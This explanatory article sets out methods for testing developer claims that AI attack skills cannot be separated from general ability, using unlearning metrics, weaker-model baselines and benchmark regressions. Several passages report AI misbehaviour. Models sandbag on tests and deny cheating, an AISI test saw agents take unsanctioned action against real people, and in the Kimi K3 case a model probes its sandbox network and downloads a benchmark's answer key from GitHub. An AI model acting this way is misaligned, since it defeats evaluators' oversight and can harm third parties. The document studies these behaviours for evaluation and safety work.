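# How outsiders could test a developer's claim that a dangerous skill is inseparable

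## What does it mean to call a dangerous skill inseparable?

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous skills before release, and sometimes find skills that nobody set out to teach. The developer may then make an inseparability claim, which is that the skill came with general competence and that the developer cannot remove or avoid it without a serious loss of general ability, meaning performance across ordinary tasks such as coding, reasoning and long stretches of independent work. If the claim is true, the developer has to choose between a capable model with guards around it and a weaker model, but if not, it could have built a capable model without the skill.

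The best-known statement of this kind came from the AI company Anthropic on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. The model could find undiscovered flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to make a computer do something its owner has not allowed. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these capabilities, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They added that these improvements make the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws.

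Anthropic claimed less here than readers tend to assume. Carlini and colleagues did not write that anyone had tried to leave the skill out, or to remove it, and failed. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also stretched the wording by reporting that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all. By the summer Anthropic was using similar words about other models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model), the company wrote that it "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks and that any such skill "likely comes from general improvements in capability". It repeated this for Claude Opus 5 in July. The word "likely" shows that the explanation of where the skill comes from is an inference.

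### How a model comes by a skill

A language model consists mostly of its weights, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) defines as the numerical values of the model's parameters. Training adjusts these values. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of web pages, books and code. Mid-training continues this on a smaller, chosen collection, often heavy in code or mathematics. Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant, partly by having it imitate good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and has its weights adjusted to favour what scored well. Fine-tuning is further training, usually brief, on a narrow set of data.

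The borders between these stages are conventions, and *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) calls it "simply a choice" which of three successive stages a developer labels pretraining. Developers measure the result of training with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some developers publish the weights (open weights), so anyone can download the model and fine-tune it. Others keep the weights on their own computers (closed weights), and customers can only send requests.

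"Did not explicitly train" can mean only that the developer gave the model no exploit-writing tasks during reinforcement learning. Pretraining may still have included years of published exploits. Mythos Preview's evidently included some, because when Carlini and colleagues asked it to exploit known flaws in Linux, it referred in a few cases to walkthroughs that other people had already published. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the training data as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, with some cleaning and filtering. The model may well have learned from old walkthroughs the techniques it used on undiscovered flaws, though it cannot have learned from them where those flaws were.

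### Four claims that travel together

Statements like Anthropic's can easily be read as four claims at once. The emergence claim is that the skill appears without training aimed at it. The filtering claim is that no choice of training data would keep the skill out without crippling the model. The removal claim is that nobody can remove the skill from the finished model without doing similar damage. The dual-use claim is that attackers and defenders use the same skill.

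Anthropic claimed that the skill was emergent and dual-use. Only the filtering and removal claims are about separability, and neither follows from emergence, though it is easy to assume that a skill nobody taught could not have been prevented.

Biology is a case where the emergence claim holds but the filtering claim fails. A model trained on a broad range of web text learns about dangerous pathogens without anyone intending it, because some of that text discusses them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers filtered text related to biological hazards out of a model's pretraining data. Their model was more than ten times as resistant to acquiring the knowledge through later fine-tuning as models that relied on post-training protections. That figure measures resistance to relearning, not the loss of general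 ability. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) measured that loss in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, for several subjects at once, including virology and cybersecurity. They compared models trained on unfiltered and filtered data, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As size grew, the filtered models fell further behind on the missing subjects, while the gap on everything else stayed small.

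The same researchers also built a counterexample to the removal claim. They added small extra blocks to a network, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When a batch of training text came from virology, the virology block always learned from it, but the shared part of the network did so only about half the time. After training, switching off a block removed the model's knowledge of that subject. Their 800-million-parameter model performed nearly as well on general text as an ordinary one. With a block off, it resisted brief retraining on the missing subject about as well as a model that had never seen that subject.

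The builders had to prepare for the removal before training began, so the result doesn't help a developer who discovers a dangerous skill in a finished model. "Cybersecurity" here also meant research papers on the subject, and the score measured how well a small model predicted such text. A poor score doesn't show that the method could make a capable model unable to write an exploit.

The evidence is harder to interpret for ordinary finished models. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) used skill in the programming language Perl as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill. By editing a single layer of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, they cut its rate of working Perl programs by more than half in all five runs, while keeping damage to its Python and Bash within the limits they had set. Retraining the edited models on eight examples then restored at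 least half of the lost performance. Proud and Fram had selectively suppressed the skill without deleting it, so whether their result refutes the removal claim depends on what counts as removal.

The dual-use claim is different because it concerns what a skill is good for. It gives a reason to keep the skill but leaves open whether a developer could remove it. It is also only partly true. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor they compared with Mythos Preview, was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, so a model useful to defenders and poor at exploits did exist for a while. But they also describe a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that at first looked harmless from the source code because a standard protection seemed to cover it. Only the attempt to exploit it showed that the protection did not apply. Defenders therefore lose something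 when a model cannot write exploits, though probably less than attackers do.

### Refusing a task and being unable to do it

An attack skill is a model's ability to do an offensive task, whether or not it agrees to do it. Safeguards (refusal training, classifiers that screen requests and answers, rules about who gets access) block the use of a skill but don't remove it from the model. For example, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known flaw from a description of it. The success rate was 52.7% with safeguards off and zero with the default safeguards on.

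Anthropic sells one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. When Fable 5's classifiers detect cybersecurity work, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. These scores don't show that Anthropic has separated exploit-writing from general ability, because they reflect the rerouting. An outsider who tests only the public version of a model is largely measuring its safeguards, which is why developers also keep a "helpful-only" version, without safeguards, for some of their own tests.

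Refusal can also sit in the weights themselves, where it looks more like inability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, puts refusal training in a different category from methods that limit what a model can do. Such training, it writes, modifies "surface-level behaviors without altering underlying model capabilities", and it describes the methods that do aim at capabilities as still largely experimental. Proud and Fram give a homely illustration. They trained two models to refuse questions such as "What is the capital of Canada?", and both refused all 159 test questions. Asked instead to judge candidate answers with a yes or no, the models picked the right place about 91% of the time when it was on the list, against 96% for the untouched model. (The candidates came from a weaker model, whose own most frequent guess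 did about as well over the whole set, so the test is less damning than it sounds.)

The distinction matters most for models with open weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a developer cannot recall a model people have downloaded, and that its safeguards are easier to remove. If the weights are closed, a developer can keep the skill and hope that safeguards will prevent its misuse. An inseparability claim is convenient for a company with that plan, which is a reason to test the claim but not evidence that it is false.

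### Finding a flaw, exploiting it, breaking into a network

"Cyberattack skill" covers at least three abilities, and the answer about separability may differ for each.

Mythos Preview found and exploited, without help, a FreeBSD flaw that a standard protection seemed to cover. The case shows that finding a flaw and exploiting it are different kinds of work. To find the flaw, the model had to notice that the system copied up to 400 bytes of a stranger's data into a space with room for 96, which is the sort of reading a careful reviewer does every day. To exploit it, the model had to string together fragments of code already present in the system so that they did something new. The result ran to over 1,000 bytes and only 200 would fit, so the model split it across six requests.

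Models have been able to find software flaws without being able to exploit them reliably. Opus 4.6 found flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, but when Carlini and colleagues had it try to exploit them, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits on the same exercise. The improvement is real but narrower than the count implies, because Anthropic found that almost every success in the formal version of the test used the same two flaws. Mythos Preview stayed ahead when the testers removed those flaws.

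In a multi-step intrusion, by contrast, the attacker moves from machine to machine inside a network, collecting passwords and permissions on the way to some goal. Testers measure a model's ability to do this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with common real-world weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated corporate attack that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more.

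Skill at intrusion does not track skill at exploits very closely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that Mythos 5 is modestly better than Mythos Preview at tasks like exploit development. Yet it also reports that, by July 2026, only Mythos Preview had completed an industrial-control range run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and that it did so in three of ten attempts. Opus 5 roughly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws and on the institute's ranges overall, but was much worse at exploiting flaws. Ten attempts is a small sample, but these results suggest that "the attack skill" is several skills that can vary separately.

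Flaw-finding is the most likely of the three skills to be bound up with general ability, because it is hard to imagine a strong programmer who cannot spot a missing length check. Intrusion relies on patience, bookkeeping and ordinary system administration, which customers also want. Exploit-writing is more specialised, with named techniques and its own literature. Carlini and colleagues call it "a mostly mechanical process" of chaining well-understood parts. If any of the three can be left out with little loss of general ability, it is probably exploit-writing, though a model that reasons well about computer memory might work out the techniques for itself.

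### Why biology may give a different answer

Compared with finding software flaws, making biological weapons depends more on knowing specific facts about pathogens, laboratory steps, what goes wrong and how to fix it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes the danger as models supplying details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. A filter can recognise the literature that contains these facts. A model that lacks them also has trouble recovering them by trial and error, because a wrong guess shows up only in a laboratory. By contrast, a model looking for software flaws can run the program, check whether its guess was right and try again, as Mythos Preview did in Anthropic's tests.

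Proud and Fram may have found the same contrast. When they edited several layers at once, they reached their removal target for Perl without damage elsewhere in at most two of five runs. For facts about film directors, they did so in at least two of five runs with every choice of layers. They used different recipes and stopping rules for Perl and for the director facts, so this evidence is only suggestive.

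The contrast between biology and exploit-writing is one of degree. Knowledge of how to make vaccines overlaps with knowledge of how to make weapons, as Roland and colleagues note, so filtering has drawbacks in biology too. Facts also matter most for weapons that already exist. To judge whether Sonnet 5 could help with novel ones, Anthropic set it a task in modelling and designing RNA sequences and compared its performance with that of 57 skilled human participants. Such work depends less on recall and more on reasoning, which makes that part of biology closer to exploit-writing than to a list of pathogens.

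## What result would support the claim, and what would refute it?

If a dangerous skill such as exploit-writing or pathogen knowledge is inseparable, removing it should also reduce the model's general ability. To check this, a tester has to measure how much of the skill was removed, how much other ability was lost with it, and how hard the skill is to recover.

### How much went, and at what cost

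Let a0 be the model's score on attack tasks before the attempt and a1 its score afterwards. Let aref be the score of a model that lacks the skill. The share of the skill removed is

r = (a0 − a1) / (a0 − aref)

so r is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the model now does no better than one without the skill. Collateral damage is the drop on general tasks, from g0 to g1:

c = g0 − g1

If the claim is true, r stays small whenever c is small. The developer should say in advance how large a c it would call serious, because otherwise it could count any loss as support for the claim. The same calculation works for filtering, where "before" and "after" are paired checkpoints, two versions of one model that differ only in whether they had the attack-related training.

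Published results already allow a rough estimate of r. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, edited the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to lower its score on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The average score fell from 62.1% to 38.9%, and the model kept 95.8% of its performance on general benchmarks. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, and the edit removed about 63% of the model's score above that level (r ≈ 0.63). On the cybersecurity questions alone, r is about 0.59, but a model can answer those questions without being able to write an exploit.

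The score from guessing is a natural aref for WMDP, but exploit-writing has no such obvious floor. Zero may be too low, because a strong programmer who has never seen an exploit might still manage the easy ones. The proper reference is an equally capable model that never had the attack training, but hardly anyone has one. If an edit lowers the attack score from 80 to 50, r is 0.38 with aref at zero and 0.6 with aref at 30, so choosing zero favors a developer defending the claim. For facts about film directors, Proud and Fram avoided this problem by setting the floor with questions about films that do not exist.

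A single average for general ability can also hide which abilities were damaged. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method for moving hazardous knowledge into a detachable part of a model. After that part was removed, scores on three general benchmarks stayed above 91% of the original in every setting, but one model's score on subjects closely related to the removed biology fell to about 60%. Debugging, code review and patching are closely related to exploit-writing, so they need a separate score. If a tester counts them as attack skill instead, c will not include any loss in them.

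Small values of c are hard to distinguish from zero. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares two slightly different ways of making a small model forget. One version of the model scored 3.7 points lower than the other on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. That difference is only two thirds of its standard error, so it may well be chance. With a test of that size, neither a developer nor a critic could show whether a removal lowered coding ability by three points or not at all.

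### How hard it is to get the skill back

The last measurement comes from a recovery test, in which the tester tries to restore the skill, for example by briefly retraining the edited model on attack tasks. Under the standard for complete removal in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), restoring the skill should be about as hard as teaching it to a model that never had it. Proud and Fram's edited models fall far short of that standard, since they needed eight examples to regain half of their lost Perl ability.

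How thoroughly a skill must be removed to refute the claim depends on who will have the model's weights. If the weights are closed, a skill that no request can bring out is gone for most purposes, even if retraining would restore it. The exceptions are when the developer sells fine-tuning or someone steals the weights. If the weights are open, a removal counts only if the skill is expensive to restore. The developer of a closed model therefore can't fairly reject a removal for failing the open-weight standard.

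A failure to recover the skill is evidence only if the recovery test is strong enough. Proud and Fram skipped the test for one of their methods because their retraining could not restore even half of what a standard method had removed. If retraining had also failed on that method, the result would not have shown whether the knowledge was gone.

The choice of retraining data also matters. If training on ordinary programming restores exploit-writing about as fast as training on exploits does, the skill depends on general ability, and this result is better evidence for the developer's claim than a failed attempt to delete the skill. If only training on exploits restores it, the developer could presumably have kept exploits out of the training data.

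### The weaker-model baseline

A large r with a small c does not by itself refute the claim, because it can occur without any selective removal. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. It will finish about 60% of its attempts. If an edit makes the model slightly less accurate in general, so that each step succeeds 90% of the time, it will finish about 35%. Its single-step accuracy has dropped by five points and its exploit score by 25, even though the edit did not target exploits.

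The remedy is to compare the edited model with a generally weaker model that has the same attack score. Take these invented figures:

| Model | Attack tasks | General tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 80 |
| Weaker sibling | 50 | 68 |
| Edited model | 50 | 78 |

The sibling, which represents what a developer gets by simply building a less capable model, scores 30 attack points and 12 general points below the original. The edited model has the same drop in attack points but loses only two general points, so the skill is largely separable. If the edited model had scored 69 on general tasks, just one point above the sibling, the developer could fairly say that the edit had just made the model worse.

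The example shows separability only down to an attack score of 50. The remaining skill may be harder to remove, so the tester should repeat the comparison with deeper edits and weaker siblings. Das and Roy's results suggest that further removal does more damage to general ability. When they widened their edit from 1% to 5% of the parameters, the WMDP score fell by another 2.4 points and the model lost a further 4.3% of its general ability.

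The fairest sibling to compare against comes from the same family and was trained on a similar mix of data. A sibling trained heavily in security would reach an attack score of 50 with less general ability than an ordinary model, which would make the edit look better than it is.

Rathi and Radford (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a benign proxy. They trained models that learned nothing from the medical words in their training text. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Yet it showed no noticeable loss on multiple-choice questions outside medicine. An unfiltered model trained with so little computation would be poor at everything, so general weakness can't explain the filtered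 model's results. Removing whole documents instead of single words was much less effective, because an unfiltered model would then need about one thirtieth of the computation to match the filtered one on medical text.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists met the same problem in people with brain injuries. One patient who understands speech but cannot produce it does not prove that the two abilities are separate, because speaking may just be harder, so that almost any injury would affect it first. A second patient who speaks fluently but cannot understand speech rules out that explanation. Hans-Lukas Teuber named this pattern double dissociation in 1955. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the usual example, in which injuries to Broca's area of the brain impair speech production and injuries to Wernicke's area impair comprehension.

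For AI models, the pattern would be one model with general ability but no attack skill, and another with the attack skill but little general ability. Only the first would refute the claim, because the developer says nobody can build such a model. The second would rule out the idea that exploit-writing is just a hard kind of programming that only very capable models can do, but it would not show that a very capable model could lack the skill.

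Critics have long doubted how much double dissociations reveal. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* notes that the inference from them traditionally rests on the contested assumption that the mind consists of separate modules. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater argues that two tasks can dissociate in both directions even if their mechanisms overlap almost completely. *Systemic neuropsychology* applies more directly to language models, since it points out that double dissociations can appear in artificial neural networks that have no separable components in any strong sense.

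These objections are serious for anyone studying how a mind is built, but they matter much less here, because an auditor only needs to know whether someone can produce a model with one ability and not the other. Chater's case even helps the critics of inseparability, because it shows that two tasks could share nearly all their mechanisms and still be separated by damage to the few they don't share. So a developer may be right that writing exploits and writing patches draw on the same understanding of code, but wrong that a model can't have one ability without the other.

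A better reason for caution is that models, like patients with brain injuries, differ in more than the ability being studied. Claude Opus 5 keeps up with Claude Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at exploiting them, which looks like half of a double dissociation. But the two models may also differ in size, data and post-training, and any of these could explain the gap. Comparing paired checkpoints of one model, from before and after the intervention, would settle the matter. Neuropsychologists can rarely make that comparison because they usually meet patients only after the injury.

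### Why a failed removal counts for less than a successful one

A developer who calls a dangerous skill inseparable is claiming that no method can separate it from the model's general ability. A single removal that lasts, spares general ability and beats the weaker-model baseline would refute that claim, at least for that skill in models of roughly that kind. A failed attempt would not prove the claim, because another method might still work.

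Das and Roy's comparison shows that the loss of general ability depends heavily on the method used to remove the knowledge. They also tried gradient ascent, a blunt technique that trains a model to make the unwanted answers less likely. It lowered the WMDP score to 39.8%, close to the 38.9% their own method reached, but it reduced general ability by 12.6% instead of 4.2%. A laboratory that had tried only gradient ascent would have reported three times the loss and might have concluded, in good faith, that the knowledge was badly entangled with everything else.

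Failed attempts to separate the skill can still support the claim, and they support it more strongly when the methods were more likely to work on a separable skill. Suppose an outsider initially thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. If each method had an 80% chance of failing on a separable skill, five independent failures would raise the probability of the claim to only about 75%. If each had a 30% chance of failing, three independent failures would raise it to about 97%. Real failures are rarely independent, because the methods borrow from one another, so they support the claim less than these figures suggest.

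Current methods for editing finished models look more like the weak ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that specific capabilities have so far been hard to remove robustly, and none of the methods Proud and Fram tried met all their requirements, even for Perl or film facts. Those failures are poor evidence that a model needs to know who directed which film in order to reason. If the same methods failed on exploit-writing, that would be equally poor evidence that the skill is inseparable.

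Repeated failures to remove the dangerous skill should count as real support for the claim only if each method had first removed a comparable harmless skill from the same model, durably and with little loss of other abilities. The attempts should include data filtering and modular training as well as edits to finished weights, since these are likely to fail for different reasons. The evidence would be stronger if some of the people making the attempts had wanted to succeed. If general ability still fell each time about as far as it does in weaker models in the same family, outsiders would have good grounds to accept the claim.

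Refutations have limits too. Rathi and Radford's success with medicine makes the filtering claim less plausible in general, but it does not show that anyone can filter out exploit-writing. Similarly, a method invented in December would not prove that a developer was dishonest when it said in April that it knew of none.

### What spoils the measurement

All of this assumes that the scores reflect what the models can do. Often they do not, and the errors can favour either side.

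If a tester mistakes refusal for inability, a1 falls and r comes out too high. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemistry and biology. Models with comparable hazardous knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted persistent requests for it. Some of this resistance came from providers' servers rather than the models, because the servers silently dropped up to 78.6% of requests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) avoids the problem by testing with some safety filters disabled and with access to the open internet, but such tests can be dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber test in July 2026 during which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

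**Weak elicitation** can make an edit look as if it removed a skill that the model still has. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance through suitable instructions, tools, time and repeated attempts. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens (fragments of words). A model with a true success rate of one in ten will fail all ten attempts about a third of the time, so a tester who saw ten failures after an edit could easily attribute them to the edit. Both versions need the same budget, and the edited one may need new instructions, because an edit can break the approach that worked before and leave another intact.

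A model may deliberately underperform on a test it could pass, either because its developer trained it to or because it recognises the test. Underperforming on the attack tasks makes a removal look more effective than it is, while underperforming on the general tasks makes it look more damaging, which would suit a developer defending the claim. The recovery test offers some protection. A handful of examples should not teach exploit-writing from nothing, so if the score rises sharply after so little training, the model already had the skill. Asking the model whether it held back is not a good substitute, because in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models that had tried to cheat often did not admit it when asked.

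**Tests that are too easy or too hard.** According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a test of long cyber tasks, at the end of 2025. Closed models had their first successes a few months later. When a0 is zero, the test cannot show a loss of skill. If both versions score near the maximum, an attack test will hide a real loss of skill, which favours the claim, and a general test will hide collateral damage, which counts unfairly against it.

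A model that finds leaked answers can pass a test without having the skill. AISI found that every model it checked for cheating in its cyber tests tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI reads the records of its published tests by hand and knows of no successful cheating in those results.

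### Kimi K3 and the answer key

In August 2026 a smaller tester, the American start-up Frontier Security, reported a case where the cheating worked. It was testing Kimi K3 on a hacking challenge, using Inspect, AISI's free software for running such tests. The model was supposed to work in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with no way to look things up. *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) explains that the settings blocked most of the web but allowed connections to a few sites that supply software packages and to GitHub, where programmers share code. Kimi K3 checked its network access, found GitHub open, downloaded the benchmark's official files and read the solution from them instead of solving the challenge.

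*China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, said that the model "broke out of a cyber-testing environment". AISI's spokesperson called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users are responsible for configuring Inspect (Ticong, 2026, *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*). Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, conceded that the sandbox had a leak but argued that a model with better guardrails would not have used it.

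This run is poor evidence for Singer's further claim to Bloomberg that the lack of guardrails makes Kimi K3 "a very good hacking model". Downloading an answer key takes initiative and a basic knowledge of networks, but we can learn almost nothing from it about whether the model could have solved the challenge honestly. In NIST's test, the model got through a simulated network once, which is much better evidence of attack skill.

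The same leak could badly mislead someone testing an inseparability claim. Suppose an edit removed exploit-writing completely but left the model able to download the solutions. The model would score as well as before, r would be zero, and the skill would appear impossible to remove. According to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment researchers say*, Frontier's researchers warned that other capable models with the same access could probably find the same shortcut. They recommend blocking all network access by default and checking the commands and network traffic behind a score before trusting it.

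## Do attack skills rise in step with general ability across models?

An outsider with no access to a model's weights or training data can still compare published scores. The cheapest test takes many models, plots each one's attack score against its general ability, and fits a line:

attackₘ = a + b × generalₘ + eₘ

The constants a and b are the same for every model m, and b is how many more attack points a model usually scores for each extra point of general ability. The residual eₘ is the part of a model's attack score that its general ability does not predict. A very capable model far below the line would count against the inseparability claim, while one far above it would show only that attack skill can be higher than general ability predicts.

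If the claim is true, models' attack scores should closely track their general ability. But the two could also rise together because AI developers train on similar data and try to improve everything at once. Similarly, children's spelling and arithmetic both improve with each year of school because schools teach both, not because spelling depends on multiplication. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task. In the "contingent" world, developers do separate work for each skill and happen to do all of it. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both, so telling them apart requires experiments that vary the training.

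Comparing models released years apart also inflates the correlation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs that cover different subjects. It warns that benchmarks with results spanning many years tend to correlate more strongly, because a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 one on almost any test. The residuals are most informative when the models came out within a few months of each other.

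### Hazardous knowledge and the general factor

The best-known study of this kind, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), addressed a different question, whether benchmarks that developers present as measures of safety mostly measure general ability. It collected several dozen models' scores on twelve general tests, put the tests on the same scale, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varied most across models. This sum captured 70.8% of the variation among chat models and 78.3% among models without assistant training. Ren and colleagues used it as each model's general score and correlated that score with the model's rank on each safety test.

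"Safetywashing" measured hazardous knowledge with the WMDP benchmark, inverting the scores so that less knowledge counted as safer. The inverted scores had correlations with general ability of −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cybersecurity, meaning that more capable models knew more of the dangerous material. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) had only a weak negative correlation with general ability.

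A correlation of 0.86 leaves about a quarter of the variation in the models' cyber ranking unexplained. More importantly, although the two scores rise together across models, editing a single model can separate the two scores, as Das and Roy's edit did on the same test.

Later studies agree that one factor dominates but disagree about how much variation it leaves unexplained. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* (2026), a factor analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks, found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found statistical support for five factors, and for six after allowing for model size. In Epoch's data, the main component covered about half the variation. A weaker component, barely distinguishable from noise, set apart Anthropic's models, which were good at long computer tasks and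 less good at vision and mathematics. Epoch reads this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding.

Some cybersecurity tests may correlate with general ability because they measure little else. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that most of the tasks ranked the models along one axis. Regressing scores from such tests on general ability would leave small residuals even if exploit-writing were a quite separate skill. In biology, Jin and colleagues similarly conclude that a model's general proficiency in science overstates its operational knowledge of hazards unless the tester scores different kinds of question separately.

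Amazon's Nova Premier model seems to know more about security than its predecessor, Nova Pro, without being better at carrying out attacks. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) infer this from Amazon's tests in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*. Nova Premier answered more security questions correctly than Nova Pro but did no better on forty capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

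That inference is weak because Amazon tested the model with its safeguards on. In one challenge the model outlined a correct attack, but a content filter stopped it before it could write the code. In others it described the right method and went no further, which Krishna and colleagues attribute partly to safety training. A test of forty challenges would also miss a modest improvement. In biology the pattern was reversed. The model gained two points on WMDP's biology questions and 14 on a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, so a knowledge test can understate practical progress as well as overstate it.

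### How far ahead was Mythos Preview?

Claude Mythos Preview is the obvious candidate for a model whose attack skills exceed what its general ability would predict. After its announcement in April 2026, sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence in June and combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-writing, into one index.

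A plain average would not do, because different models had taken different tests. Epoch instead assumes that the score of model m on benchmark b follows an S-shaped curve:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αᵦ(Cₘ − Dᵦ)))

Here Cₘ is the model's capability, Dᵦ the benchmark's difficulty, and αᵦ how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* first estimates the difficulties and slopes from general and cyber results together, then holds them fixed and finds the capability that best matches each model's cyber scores alone. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. It also lowers the maximum score for tests that contain impossible tasks. For ExploitGym, a set of 898 real flaws, Epoch treats 65% as a perfect score because the test's creators estimated that only 60–70% of the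 flaws allow a full exploit.

On this index Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. The intervals overlap, so the size of the difference between the two models is uncertain.

Epoch found two reasons why the sceptics had seen no difference. Some early results came from an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5; the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Many early comparisons also used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

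Harder tests soon appeared. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and checks 16 steps from triggering a flaw to running any code the attacker likes. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview reached the last step on 21 of the flaws, while no other model reached it on any of them in the same set-up. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded in the intended way 157 times, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6. Cheng and colleagues published these results for Anthropic, which ran the Claude models itself, though ExploitBench's creators checked the results on their test.

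The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Strong models already scored near the maximum on every public test of flaw-finding that Epoch knew of, so Epoch counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations disclosed. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their own software, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In the heavily audited code library curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview's advantage is probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. This roughly fits the idea that flaw-finding comes with general programming skill,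 while exploit-writing needs something more.

Epoch's indexes can show whether a particular model does better or worse at cyber tasks than its general score predicts, which is the comparison that matters here. The seven-month lead doesn't by itself show whether attack skill is separable, because Epoch measured it against the calendar. A model seven months ahead in everything would do exactly as well at cyber tasks as its general score predicts, giving a residual of zero. The indexes also can't show whether attack skill has grown faster than general ability over the years, because Epoch scales each subject's index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one.

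### The choice of general test

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has enough figures for a small version of that comparison. CAISI is the AI testing centre inside NIST, and GLM-5.2 is an open-weight Chinese model from June 2026. The general tests in the table are GPQA Diamond, which asks graduate-level science questions, and PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language. The residuals come from fitting the line to these four models twice, once with each general test.

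| Model | ExploitBench (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | PortBench (%) | Residual using GPQA | Residual using PortBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 92.9 | 80.1 | +17 | +7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 95.5 | 78.0 | −6 | −8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 90.9 | 60.7 | +3 | +2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 91.4 | 41.7 | −15 | −1 |

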